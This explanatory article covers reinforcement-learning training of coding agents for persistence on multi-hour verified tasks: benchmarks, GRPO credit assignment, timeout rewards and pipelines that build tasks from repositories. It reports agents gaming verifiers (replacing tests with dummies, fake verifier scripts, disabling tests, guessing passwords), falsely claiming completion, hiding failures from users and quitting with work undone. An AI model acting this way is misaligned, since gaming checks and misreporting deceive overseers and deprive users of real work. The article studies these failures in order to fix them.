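# Training coding and research agents to persist with multi-hour tasks that can be checked automatically

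## What a long checkable task is, and how agents give up on one

A coding or research agent is a language model that works on a computer in a loop, reading files, running commands, editing code and looking at the results until it submits its work or runs out of time. Developers train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the behaviour in the better-scoring attempts more likely. The tasks have grown longer, and one attempt can now take hours. The result may be a working feature, a port of a program to another language or a reproduction of a research result, which a program then checks without human review. On such long tasks, agents often stop while there is still work they could do, or say they have finished when they have not. One aim of training on long tasks is to prevent this.

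*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of such tasks, including writing a C compiler from scratch in Rust. A compiler turns code into instructions that a processor can run. The agent has to build every stage, from reading the C text to generating code for ordinary 64-bit processors. It may use gcc, the standard open-source C compiler, for the last steps of assembling and linking, but not to compile any C. A scoring program then runs 896 comparisons between the agent's compiler and gcc, and the agent passes only if the behaviour matches in all of them.

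The *environment* is the sandboxed computer, with its files and tools, in which the agent works. A *task* consists of an instruction, a starting state of the environment and a *verifier*, the program that inspects the end state and gives the score. The compiler's verifier also checks that the submission really is a compiler and not a wrapper that hands the C code to gcc. For some other tasks, the verifier includes a model as judge. For example, an agent opens a newly built chat application in a browser and tries to use it as a customer would. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, from the instruction to the submission or the time limit. The *harness* is the software that connects the model to the environment. It runs the model's commands, returns the output and manages how much of the growing record the model can see. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are commercial harnesses.

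The compiler task comes with three suites of *visible tests*, about 780 tests in all, which the agent may run as often as it likes. A fourth suite, of *hidden tests*, is run only at the final scoring. Each task in SWE-Marathon also has a *reference solution*, written by a human and kept from the agent. It shows that a solution exists and that the verifier accepts it. The designers also check that an agent that does nothing fails.

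When an agent builds a compiler from nothing, every test of its output fails at the start. In many training tasks, the agent instead changes a program that already works, so the verifier needs two kinds of tests. *Fail-to-pass tests* fail before the change and must pass after it, which shows that the new feature exists. *Pass-to-pass tests* pass before the change and must still pass after it, which catches damage to the old features. *Marathoner* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small open model on such tasks, took the fail-to-pass tests from the code change in which human developers had added the feature, and the pass-to-pass tests from the project's existing suite.

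### Learning from a checked result

Reinforcement learning from checkable outcomes needs little more than these parts. The developer starts several rollouts of the same task (Zhang and colleagues ran eight), each in its own copy of the environment. The rollouts differ because the model picks its words and commands partly at random. When each rollout ends, the verifier gives it an *outcome reward*, which is based only on the end state and is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for anything else. Training then adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the choices in successful rollouts more likely and those in failed ones less likely. GRPO, a common algorithm for this, scores each rollout relative to the others on the same task.

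Nobody has to grade the individual steps, which is very convenient when an attempt contains hundreds of them, but this also makes the training signal crude. A compiler that matches gcc on 895 of 896 programs gets the same reward as an empty folder. If one attempt in eight passes, training reinforces everything the agent did in that attempt, including pointless commands as well as the decision to keep going when the compiler was nearly right.

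The same kind of task can be used for training or testing. Both SWE-Marathon and Marathoner package their tasks in Harbor, an open format for running agents in sandboxes. But SWE-Marathon tests finished models, so its results can show how agents behave over long attempts but not which part of their training caused that behavior.

### What persistence means

Persistence is continuing useful work until the task is done, instead of stopping while achievable work remains. The definition specifies "useful" and "achievable" because otherwise any agent that ran for a long time would count as persistent.

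An agent's running time is a poor guide to how well it performs. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models on 26 engineering tasks with limits of 4 to 18 hours. The tasks have no pass mark, only a score that can keep rising, so the agent must decide when to stop. Agents stopped on their own in 91% of attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 used similar shares of the available time on average (75% and 74%), but scored 41.6% and 11.8%. On a task to design an electric aircraft, some agents kept working past their best design and submitted a worse one.

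Token counts, which measure the small units of text that a model reads and writes, do no better. Desai and colleagues ranked the attempts at each task by token use and found that the lowest fifth passed 11.3% of the time and the highest fifth 8.3%. Some harnesses use many times more tokens than others with the same model, so the ranking partly reflects differences between harnesses, but it doesn't support the idea that more text means more progress. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a comparison of seven models on expert-written coding tasks, the model that took the fewest steps came second and the one that took the most came fourth.

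Ability is harder to separate from persistence, since an agent may stop because it has nothing left to try. The best way to separate them is to hold the model fixed. Cole and colleagues did this with Claude Opus 5.5, changing only the time limit they stated to it. On the aircraft task, Opus scored 14.3 points higher when the stated limit was eight hours instead of four (95% confidence interval 8.2 to 20.7), and on a task to forecast storm surges it scored 7.1 points higher. No attempt reached its limit, and most of the eight-hour attempts finished within four hours. Under the shorter limit, Opus often stopped work on the aircraft after about an hour, even though it could have made the better designs within the four hours. GLM-5.3, by contrast, worked equally long and scored the same whether the stated limit for the aircraft task was eight hours or sixteen.

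Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, gave fifteen models three hours on each of 77 tasks and scored their progress every 30 minutes with a verifier that gave partial credit. Even among attempts that never passed, every model's average score was higher after three hours than after one. Of the attempts that passed, 42% did so after the first hour, so an agent that quit at one hour would have missed those successes.

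### Four ways of giving up

The clearest case is an agent that stops when it knows work remains. In one attempt at the compiler, Claude Opus 4.7 had 778 of 780 visible tests passing, noted the two failures, submitted the result as final and scored zero. The agent stopped before time ran out, though this is a mild case because most of the time had gone and Desai and colleagues do not tell agents what the limit is.

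An agent may instead declare a feasible task infeasible. Another SWE-Marathon task is to rewrite Kubernetes, a large system for running software across many machines, in Rust. The reference solution has roughly 216,000 lines. After about 25 steps, an agent with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro concluded that it couldn't feasibly do the task honestly. It then tried to pass by emptying the existing tests and adding 3,005 dummy ones, which the verifier caught. The reference solution proves that the task can be done, but not that an agent can do it in the time allowed. Desai and colleagues estimate that their tasks would take a human expert 40 to 400 hours, and the agents get 2 to 10. A passing attempt by a comparable agent would show that the task was feasible for an agent within that limit.

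Other agents submit without checking properly. On a task to extend an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for running compiled code in browsers, Opus 4.7 wrote its own test loop, saw 34,212 passes and no failures, and submitted with full confidence. The verifier ran stricter cases, including invalid programs that the interpreter should have rejected but the agent's loop had silently let through. Unlike the agent that stopped at 778 of 780, this one did not know that work remained, but both received zero reward.

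Li and colleagues measured how common such false claims of completion are. Their harness checks each claim and sends the agent back to work if the claim is wrong. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made its first claim after a median of 7 minutes, and on tasks it never solved it claimed completion 24 times on average. Across all models, 92% of claims came in attempts that never passed. This figure counts claims rather than attempts, so a few models that claim constantly weigh heavily in it. Agents can also claim completion just to get their work checked when a wrong claim carries no penalty. GPT-6 Astra still had the highest score of the fifteen models, but the same habit would ruin its score in a harness that takes the first claim as the submission.

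An agent can give up without quitting, by idling until time runs out. In one SWE-Marathon attempt, an agent issued the same command 877 times in a row. Among attempts in Claude Code, the pass rate was 41.9% for those with the least such repetition and 3.2% for those with the most. These figures do not show that repetition causes failure, since agents may well repeat commands because they are already stuck. Some waiting is also necessary for the work. At the longer time limits in OWE-Bench, two Claude models that scored among the best spent about half their time waiting for commands to finish.

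### How SWE-Marathon's agents failed

SWE-Marathon has 20 tasks: eight re-implementations of software libraries and systems, five copies of existing products such as Slack and Excel, five machine-learning projects and two optimization problems. Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and harness five times on each task, for 1,300 attempts in total. In June 2026, no combination passed more than 30% of its attempts.

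Scores on SWE-Marathon have risen since. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues listed 48.7% for GPT-6 Astra in Codex, 42.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code and 35.9% for Kimi K3, also in Claude Code. Different groups ran the two evaluations, so the rise is approximate. The best score today is probably higher than 48.7%, because the list doesn't include Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 54.6% on OWE-Bench, compared with 29.1% for Fable 5.1.

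To find out why attempts failed, Desai and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read the record of each failure and label the cause. After they removed infrastructure crashes and unclear cases, 526 failures remained.

| Label | What it covers | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty implementation | Code that does not build, a wrong algorithm, functions left as stubs | 219 | 41.6% |
| Timeout | The limit arrives before a clean submission | 165 | 31.4% |
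| Reward hacking | Gaming the verifier instead of doing the intended work | 81 | 15.4% |
| Premature termination | The agent submits early, or refuses after a brief look | 40 | 7.6% |
| Poor self-checking | The agent's own tests are too narrow, or differ from the verifier's | 21 | 4.0% |

The breakdown covers only ten of the twenty tasks and none of the product copies. Some of the 746 failures that Desai and colleagues started from must have come from runs outside the 1,300 attempts, because ten tasks account for only 650 of those attempts. GPT-5.5 was also one of the models tested, and nobody checked whether a second model would assign the same labels.

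The 7.6% of failures labelled premature termination is better read as a minimum for the share in which the agent ended the attempt with time left and work undone. The paper's summary lists premature termination among the frequent causes of failure, alongside poor self-verification and agents' reports that a task is infeasible. The summary differs from the figures partly because infeasibility has no label of its own, and much of the remaining difference comes from the order in which the labels apply. Each failure gets one label, and reward hacking, poor self-checking and faulty implementation all take priority over premature termination. An agent that leaves half the functions as stubs and submits with hours to spare can therefore count as a faulty implementation, and one that gives up on the task and attacks the verifier counts as a reward hacker. Among the agents that timed out, some were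 still making progress on the last few cases and others had stalled.

The mix of failures depends on the harness as much as on the model. When GPT-5.5 ran in Codex, 15% of its failures were premature terminations, the highest share of any configuration, and 24% were reward hacking. When it ran in Terminus 2, a plain open-source harness, 57% of its failures were reward hacking.

GPT-5.5 also marked a weakness in validation in 524 of the 526 failures (99.6%), meaning that better testing by the agent could plausibly have exposed the defect before submission. As Desai and colleagues acknowledge, a label that applies to almost every failure doesn't help distinguish between them. It also comes close to restating that the work failed a test the agent had not run. More testing would not have helped the compiler that passed 778 of 780 tests, because the agent had already seen both failures.

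## How a pass-or-fail check at the end rewards an agent for continuing

The verifier checks only the end state, so it doesn't score the decision to stop or continue. Training still shapes that decision because submitting is one of the agent's actions and gets part of the credit or blame for the result. Whether the agent learns to continue depends on how the training update assigns that credit and on the score an attempt gets if time runs out before the agent submits.

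### One GRPO update

GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models to solve maths problems. Once the verifier has graded a group of attempts at the same task, the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards in the group vary:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

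Every token the model wrote in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely, with a cap on how much one update can change any token's probability.

Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so each pass gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. A rarer success gets a larger advantage, so if only one attempt passes, it gets +2.65. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, however close some attempts came. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *SPROUT* that successes become rare as tasks get longer, because one wrong decision can spoil hours of correct work. Rewards for intermediate milestones can restore some signal, but they also create other problems.

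The original algorithm also averages over the tokens within each attempt, so a failed attempt of 100,000 tokens discourages each of its tokens only a tenth as strongly as a failed attempt of 10,000 tokens. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaced this average with division by a fixed constant, because averaging favours short attempts among the successes and long ones among the failures.

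### Submission as a learned action

An agent usually submits its work by issuing a command, just as it takes any other action. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) uses a harness in which the submit command takes no arguments and ends the attempt. Suppose that agents pass the final check when they run one more round of tests, and fail it when they submit at the first sign of success. The training update then makes early submission less likely in similar situations, without anyone writing a rule about when to stop.

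An agent can learn to submit without learning to solve the task. *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that gave 10 points for a passing submission, 0 for a failing one, −1 for an empty one and −2 for never submitting. The model was tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects. After 75 training steps, the share of attempts that ended in a submission had risen from 47.6% to 93.8%, while the share that solved the issue stayed at 0.2%. Only 22.4% of attempts changed the code, so at least 71% ended in an empty submission, which scored one point more than not submitting.

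In a second run, Sun and colleagues added small rewards for individual steps, such as a correctly formatted action, regardless of the outcome. The submission rate fell to 1.4%. They attribute the drop to reward hacking, which fits the incentive, since an agent stops earning step rewards once it submits.

### When continuing pays

A simple model shows what a pass-or-fail reward encourages. An agent can submit its work now or do more work first. Let *p* be the chance that the work passes now, *q* the chance that it passes after more work, and *t* the chance that time runs out before the agent can submit. Submitting now earns *p* on average. If a timeout scores zero, continuing earns (1 − *t*)*q*, so continuing pays when

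(1 − *t*)*q* > *p*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *p* is 0.3 and *q* is 0.5. Continuing is then the better choice when *t* is below 0.4. It earns 0.40 when *t* is 0.2 and 0.25 when *t* is 0.5, compared with 0.30 for submitting.

Training shifts the agent toward whichever choice scores better, so the agent does not have to calculate any of this, but the signal is noisy. Suppose continuing is the better choice, and four of eight attempts submit immediately while the other four continue. In about a quarter of such groups, the early submissions will pass more often by luck, and that update will favour stopping early. The benefit of continuing shows up only over many groups.

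On a long task, an agent usually does better to continue because unfinished work almost never passes. Until a compiler works as a whole, submitting it earns almost nothing, so even a small chance of finishing is worth taking. The agent that submitted its compiler with 778 of 780 visible tests passing had nothing to lose by continuing. Weak tests reduce this incentive because unfinished work is more likely to pass them. Once the work is complete, it is likely to pass, and further changes may break something. Continuing can then lower the chance of passing, in which case the agent should stop.

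The agent cannot observe *p*, however. In the tasks that *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes, the agent never sees the fail-to-pass tests or a reference solution, so its only evidence that its work is correct comes from its own checks. Training can therefore tie the decision to submit only to signs the agent can observe, such as results of tests it wrote itself. *t* may also be hidden from the agent. To help it plan, Song and colleagues had the environment report after every turn how many steps were left.

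### What a timeout is worth

A longer time limit lowers *t*, which makes continuing more attractive. Midway through training, Golubev and colleagues doubled both the maximum number of steps, from 40 to 80, and the amount of text the model could see. The pass rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 35.7% to 39.0%, but it barely changed on one newer set of issues and fell slightly on another. They also changed the pool of training tasks at that point, so the gain can't be attributed to the longer limit alone.

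The developer also chooses what a timed-out attempt scores. Golubev and colleagues used a length penalty that starts at a set number of steps and grows steadily to −1 at the maximum. An attempt that passes on the very last step scores 0, the same as a short failure, and one that reaches the limit without passing scores −1. Such a penalty discourages aimless work but removes most of the reward for a late success.

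Failed attempts tend to be longer than successful ones. In Together AI's *coderforge preview*, a dataset of coding attempts, they took 18–28% more steps on average. This may be partly because agents take longer on harder tasks and fail them more often. GRPO removes that effect by comparing attempts at the same task, but a length penalty with the same threshold for every task falls most heavily on tasks that need many steps.

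Song and colleagues had the opposite concern. Early in their training, about 20% of attempts ran out of time, steps or tokens, often because the agent kept writing and revising tests without submitting. These attempts all scored zero, although 24.3% of them had left behind code that solved the task. Average reward declined and training eventually collapsed. To address this, they submitted the current code automatically when the budget ran out and gave half the usual reward if it passed.

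A third approach is to exclude timed-out attempts from the update. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), which is not the 2026 benchmark of the same name, describes a coding agent that the company trained with the Agentica project. The agent attempted each task eight times and received a reward of 0 or 1 for each attempt. Under a rule called *compact filtering*, the update excluded any attempt that reached the maximum context length, the maximum number of steps or a 20-minute limit, even if its code would have passed.

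The developers give two reasons for filtering. First, an agent may find a correct fix without knowing it and then edit unrelated files. Rewarding that attempt would also reinforce the aimless edits. In a comparison on a smaller model, they found that filtering prevented or delayed a collapse in reward. Allowing only deliberate submissions to earn a reward also gives the agent a reason to test its work thoroughly before submitting. Second, they say that filtering reduces excessive thinking within each step and encourages reasoning across more steps. The evidence for this is weaker because, although responses got shorter and attempts took more steps during a run with filtering, they show no matching run without it.

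An ignored attempt is treated as if its advantage were zero, the same as an attempt that scored exactly the group's average. The table applies the stopping model to each treatment for the case where continuing was not worthwhile (*p* = 0.3, *q* = 0.5, *t* = 0.5). It assumes that code left at a timeout still passes with probability 0.3, that the group's average reward is 0.3, and that attempts submitted in time receive no length penalty.

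| Treatment of a timeout | Average value of continuing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Score zero | 0.25 | Submit now (0.30) |
| Score −1, as with the full length penalty of Golubev and colleagues | −0.25 | Submit now |
| Submit automatically for half reward, as Song and colleagues did | 0.325 | Continue |
| Leave out of the update, as Together AI did | 0.40 | Continue |

Filtering looks best for persistence in this calculation because it makes running out of time harmless. But Golubev and colleagues warn that in overlong attempts the agent is often stuck in a loop. If training discards these attempts, the agent is never penalized for looping and may do it more often. When Song and colleagues tried DeepSWE's filtering approach on their own model, the reward fell until training collapsed. They suggest that it worked for DeepSWE because that project used simpler tasks and started reinforcement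 learning without first fine-tuning on long attempts. In their own project, scoring timeouts as zero also ended in collapse, while training remained stable with automatic submission for half reward.

Developers can also reward late work directly, as Zhang and colleagues do with a bonus for valuable actions in the second half of an attempt.

### Tasks that cannot be done

Developers usually try to train only on tasks that have a solution. Zhang and colleagues keep the original code change as the reference solution for each task. In *FrogNano* (2026), which describes training a small coding model, a new task enters the pool only if its reference solution passes the tests. Other projects filter by the model's own results. Golubev and colleagues removed tasks that their model had never solved, which they judged probably unsolvable, and tasks that it solved more than two thirds of the time. This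 cut the pool from 7,249 tasks to 2,028. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a similar filter that left about 4,000 tasks. The filters save computing time, since the model learns nothing from a task that no attempt passes.

In a pool of solvable tasks, an attempt that ends with the report "this cannot be done" is always wrong and scores zero. Its advantage is negative if another attempt in the group passes and zero if none does, while a doubtful solution has some chance of passing. Golubev and colleagues observe that a binary reward encourages the agent to submit "at any cost", even when success is unlikely.

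Finished models behave as this bias would predict. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduced faults, such as a read-only source folder, into 102 solvable repair tasks. When the agent needed outside help, it gathered enough evidence to show this in 98.6% of attempts, yet in 33.5% it kept going until it used up its 80-step budget or hit another limit of the harness. In some attempts, it guessed passwords or disabled tests. Chen and colleagues attribute this behavior to training for completion, but they compared eight finished models and did not vary the training, so their results can't establish the cause.

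Agents may also conceal that they failed. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) found that most of the agents it tested hid a failed download from the user. GPT-5 did this much less often, which the paper attributes to OpenAI's measures against deception. A forum post by Taucher (2025), in *System card*, quotes Anthropic's review of Claude Opus 4's behaviour during reinforcement learning, in which the model gave a plausible-looking solution to a theorem-proving task it had identified as impossible.

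Adding impossible tasks to the pool would not by itself correct the bias, because every attempt at them fails under ordinary tests and so every advantage is zero. The verifier must also reward a correct report that the task is impossible, but that reward could teach the agent to give up on hard tasks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one task in ten is impossible and the agent can't tell which. Reporting every task as impossible earns an average reward of 0.10. Trying every task earns 0.225 if the agent solves a quarter of the solvable ones, but only 0.045 if it solves 5% of them. The impossible tasks must therefore contain evidence of their impossibility that an agent can find by investigating.

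Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested such a mixture on maths problems. Standard reinforcement learning cut models' refusal rate on unanswerable problems by more than 80%. When unanswerable problems made up 10% of the training data, the models recovered much of their ability to decline, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. These models only had to notice that a question lacked information, which is easier than establishing that a large port cannot be done. In work closer to agents, *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites AskBench, which uses checkable rewards to train models to ask for clarification when a request is incomplete.

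Researchers have also built impossible tasks for agents, but so far mainly for testing rather than training. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) starts with tasks that agents have solved and removes the tools that every successful attempt used. This is easy to automate, but it doesn't guarantee that the task is impossible, so a verifier that rewarded giving up could penalize an agent that found another solution. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) mixes tasks that an agent should complete with tasks it should decline, and uses the scores to choose a harness without changing the model.

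Changing the harness can help substantially. When Chen and colleagues gave agents a tool to hand problems to a human, the share of attempts that exhausted their budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. However, the tool also led a few agents to hand over tasks they could have recovered by retrying, and it made almost no difference to Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rarely used it.

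## Building feature-sized tasks from the history of code repositories

Training on long tasks takes thousands of them, each with a starting state, an instruction, a verifier and a known solution. Public code repositories contain most of this material. On GitHub, the main site for sharing code, developers usually propose a change as a *pull request*, which contains the new code, a description and often tests. The repository keeps earlier versions, so a program can restore the code as it stood before the change, and an agent can then try to implement the change itself.

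### Marathoner's pipeline

Zhang and colleagues chose 10,000 repositories to cover many programming languages and kinds of software, from web interfaces and database engines to scientific libraries such as SciPy. From these they took 100,000 pull requests that added substantial new functionality. They divided the pull requests into three groups by the number of new lines of code, in a ratio of 2:3:5, so that the largest changes made up half the pool.

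| Band | New lines of code | Pull requests | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100–200 | 20,000 | 5 hours |
| Medium | 200–1,000 | 30,000 | 10 hours |
| Hard | Over 1,000 | 50,000 | 20 hours |

For each pull request, the pipeline copies the repository and restores it to the last commit, or saved version, before the change. The first comment on the pull request becomes the instruction, because developers usually describe the change there. If there is no such comment, the pipeline looks for a matching passage in the release notes. If it finds none, a language model writes the instruction from the code change.

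The pull request also supplies the fail-to-pass tests and the reference solution, while the pass-to-pass tests come from the project's test suite. An agent succeeds only if every test passes.

The sandbox is a clean copy of Ubuntu with internet access but no compilers or project libraries, because Zhang and colleagues consider project setup part of the job. In one hard task, the agent must change how Qiskit, a quantum computing library, represents loops and conditions, moving them from Python objects into Rust. In one attempt, their trained model worked for 11.8 hours and made 1,273 tool calls, and it had to install Rust and Python before it could build anything.

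This recipe can mislabel tests because it labels them by whether they are old or new. A large change often alters old behaviour on purpose, so an old test may rightly fail afterwards. A new test may also cover something that already worked. It is safer to run every test on the code from before and after the change and label it by the results.

### The do-nothing and reference-solution checks

Running the verifier twice exposes many broken tasks. The first run scores the untouched starting state, which must fail. If it passes, the tests can't detect that the feature is missing. The second run scores the reference solution, which must pass. If it fails, the environment or the tests are faulty, and an agent's failure at the task would be little evidence about its ability.

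Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the AI company's first open-weight model, applies these checks to tasks that agents carry out through a command line. It repeats each run five times and requires the same score every time. This helps catch flaky tests, which pass or fail at random, but a test that fails one run in ten still passes all five 59% of the time.

Flakiness matters more as the number of tests grows. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that tasks based on fixing reported issues typically have ten or even a hundred times as many pass-to-pass tests as fail-to-pass tests. If a task has 1,000 tests and each fails at random once in 10,000 runs, a correct solution will fail about one time in ten.

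Even perfectly repeatable test runs check only two versions of the code, one with none of the work done and one with the original developer's complete solution. They don't show whether the tests would accept a different correct solution or reject a half-finished one. They also don't show whether the instruction contains enough information, because the original developer didn't rely on it.

Reflection calls the reference-solution check "necessary but not sufficient". A script that installs a finished solution can pass in an environment that lacks the tools an agent needs to produce one. Reflection therefore also had a strong model attempt each command-line task and discarded the tasks it did not solve within a set number of attempts. This filter also removes sound tasks that are merely very hard, some of which could be useful for training persistence.

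Zhang and colleagues do not report running either basic check on their 100,000 tasks. They rely on the successes of Kimi K3, a much larger model that they used to produce example solutions. It passed about a quarter of 53,000 tasks in each of three harnesses, which is good evidence that the tasks it passed can be done. But they drew the reinforcement learning tasks separately, with no overlap with the data from this stage, so Kimi K3's successes don't show that those tasks work. A broken task among them would use hours of computing without producing a pass.

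### Building environments automatically

Most pipelines install the project in advance so the agent can start on the code and the verifier can run reliably. Installation is hard to automate because projects use different build tools, library versions and test programs.

Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) began *SWE-rebench V2* with 29.5 million pull requests, of which 8.6 million included tests and about 806,000 were also linked to a reported issue that could serve as the task's instruction. Filtering by repository left 584,000. A setup agent then tried once to install each project, with the result reused for every task from that repository, and succeeded for only about 20% of repositories.

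The pipeline ran each project's full test suite before and after the reference change and kept 41,349 tasks with at least one fail-to-pass test. After a check of the instructions and three repeat runs, 32,079 tasks in 20 languages remained. Many of the lost repositories were probably usable, because on 103 tasks with a known working setup, the best version of the agent succeeded 27% of the time with one attempt and 63% with ten.

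*SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead builds an environment for each pull request. An agent writes a verifier script, runs it on the code from before and after the change, and revises it until it fails on the old version and passes on the new one. This loop raised the share of successful builds from 82.6% to 94% on held-out pull requests. The full pipeline produced 807,693 tasks. It doesn't require the verifier to run the project's whole test suite, so the verifier may miss damage to existing features.

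The agent that builds the task can also cheat. Some agents wrote a script that only searched the source files for the text of the new code, which passes both basic checks without running the program. Chen, Zhang and colleagues therefore have a model inspect every script for this trick while the agent is working. In a comparison on 320 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 produced a script that distinguished the two versions in 85.0% of cases, or 77.8% after excluding these fake verifiers.

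Reflection also uses agents to build the environment and write the verifier, and then repeats the validation under training conditions. It submits the reference change the same way an agent submits its work, and grades it in a separate container with the same resource limits. This catches tasks that work on the builder's machine but fail during training, for example because they need more memory.

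These pipelines produce large numbers of tasks, but many are short. The median task in SWE-rebench V2 changes 34 lines, and nine in ten change no more than 181, so most would be too small even for Marathoner's easy band. SWE-Universe removes pull requests with very large changes because they tend to be complex or noisy, whereas Marathoner selects for large changes. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) describes a pipeline that divides the work among three agents, which set up the environment, create the tests and write the instruction. It turned 6 million pull requests into 100,000 tasks.

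Reflection also creates larger tasks from existing code rather than from a single past change. An agent studies a working repository, picks a substantial feature, and deletes its code and tests. The task is to rebuild the feature. The remaining tests must still pass after the deletion, and a hidden set of new tests must fail without the feature and pass once the original code is restored. This gives the developer some control over task size, because the agent can choose a feature that spans several parts of the program.

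### Three ways to lengthen the work

The simplest way to make a longer task is to join existing ones. Zhang and colleagues pick five tasks at random, put their repositories in one sandbox and combine the instructions. The agent has 40 hours and passes only if it solves all five. They combined 15,000 ordinary tasks into 3,000 longer ones for reinforcement learning.

Joining tasks makes success much rarer. If an agent passes each of five parts half the time, and the results are independent, it passes all five about 3% of the time. A group of eight attempts then has only a 22% chance of including a pass, so the test result provides no training signal for most groups.

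Zhang and colleagues trained with chains of two, three, five, seven and nine tasks and got the best scores with five, though scores varied by only about three points on each of two benchmarks. They used 3,000 chains for every length, so training sets with longer chains had more tasks in total, and the comparison can't separate the effect of chain length from the effect of more training data.

A second method adds requirements that depend on earlier results. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes TerminalHorizon, a system that creates command-line tasks from research into professional work rather than from pull requests alone. Once a task works, an agent proposes an extension with the same goal and checks whether the existing solution would already satisfy the new requirement. It then designs the environment so that the later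 work needs evidence or results from the earlier work.

One of their tasks is to plan staffing for a care home over six consecutive periods. Residents move, their needs change and staff become unavailable. Each plan the agent commits limits what it can do next, so it can't treat the periods as six separate problems. In one attempt at the final period, the agent found that it had given two groups of residents workloads of 19 and 17, above the limit of 15, and had to redistribute them.

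Zou and colleagues collected attempts on their 1,535 environments that averaged 52.8 turns. The highest average among the nine other methods they tested was 15.6. The Qiskit attempt was much longer, at 872 steps. Zou and colleagues used the recorded attempts for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, rather than for reinforcement learning.

In the third method, every step after the first starts from the agent's own code rather than from a reference solution. For *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) built 69 such tasks, each with 5 to 15 steps and a limit of 2 to 4 hours per step. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for the programming language Lua and then upgrades it from version 5.1 to 5.5. Version 5.3 introduces a separate type for whole numbers, so an agent that handled numbers carelessly in the first step may have to rewrite much of its work.

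Most of the verifiers also retest earlier behaviour, and an attempt counts as solved only if every step passes. The best of nine models, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 18.5% of its attempts, and 38 of the 69 tasks weren't solved by any model. Multi-step SWE is a benchmark, so these results don't show whether training on such tasks would help. Training would also make it harder to compare attempts at later steps, because each attempt builds on different code after the first step and its result partly depends on the quality of that code.

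### One long effort or several shorter ones?

Joining several tasks into one gives an agent a reason to keep working after it finishes the first part. An agent that submits after completing only some of the parts gets no reward, so training should favour agents that keep track of what remains. The individual parts can also be demanding, since half of the pool they come from consists of changes of over 1,000 lines.

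But the parts of a joined task are unconnected. The agent can do them in any order and forget each one when it is done, and a poor design in one repository never makes another harder to work on. Joined tasks therefore train something closer to a sequence of shorter efforts, with some bookkeeping, than to sustained effort on one problem. Zhang and colleagues compared training with and without chains, and with chains of different lengths. To measure how much the missing connection matters, they would also need to compare a chain with a single connected task that takes equally long.

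Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built *FEATUREARC*, a benchmark from the Chinese technology company Tencent, by searching repository histories for features that developers had extended several times, where each extension built on the previous one. Tencent had earlier tried to create connected tasks by splitting one feature request into stages, but the stages behaved largely like independent tasks.

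On the resulting 73 tasks, ten agents passed the first stage 62.7% of the time but finished with a working complete feature only 28.5% of the time. Success would also decline over a series of unrelated tasks, because each one adds a chance of failure. Stronger evidence that the stages are connected is that agents passed a stage's new tests 70.2% of the time after passing the previous stage, but 22.6% of the time after failing it. Weak agents and difficult features must explain part of this gap. But when Wang and colleagues examined the failures, they found inherited defects in 72.9% of the later stages that failed.

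The agents missed these earlier defects in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. Agents need to learn to recheck their old work when they build on it, but a chain of unrelated repositories gives them little reason to do so beyond the need to get each part right.

### Finding work that the environment has already done

A task that looks long can be short if the people or models who build its environment include a helpful file or a finished function that removes most of the work. Checking that the reference solution passes won't reveal this, because it passes with or without that help.

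Zou and colleagues look for the problem with an independent trial solver, an agent that had no part in building the task and sees only the instruction and the environment, as a trainee would. Another review then compares the record of its attempt with the work the designers intended. If the solver skipped something, the review traces the reason. In one example, the task was meant to require writing a core function, but the environment already supplied it, so the solver only had to change a single constant.

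The builder then removes the shortcut while keeping the information an agent needs, and the solver tries again. The review has to distinguish a shortcut from an efficient solution. If the solver did the intended work in fewer steps than expected, the task can stay as it is. The method is limited by the solver's ability, since any shortcut it misses stays in the task, and a stronger agent could find it during training.

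Marathoner's instructions for the Qiskit task list the Rust files to change and the new types to add to them. This makes the task fairer, because the agent doesn't have to guess what the tests expect. But much of the design is already done, so the agent gets more practice at carrying out a large plan than at making one.

### Public solutions

Every task built from a public repository's pull request has its solution on the internet, and a model may have seen it in its original training data. An agent with internet access can also look up the change or download a later release of the project. Zhang and colleagues leave internet access on so that agents can install tools. The Qiskit sandbox doesn't include the project's history, but they don't mention anything that would stop an agent from downloading the finished code.

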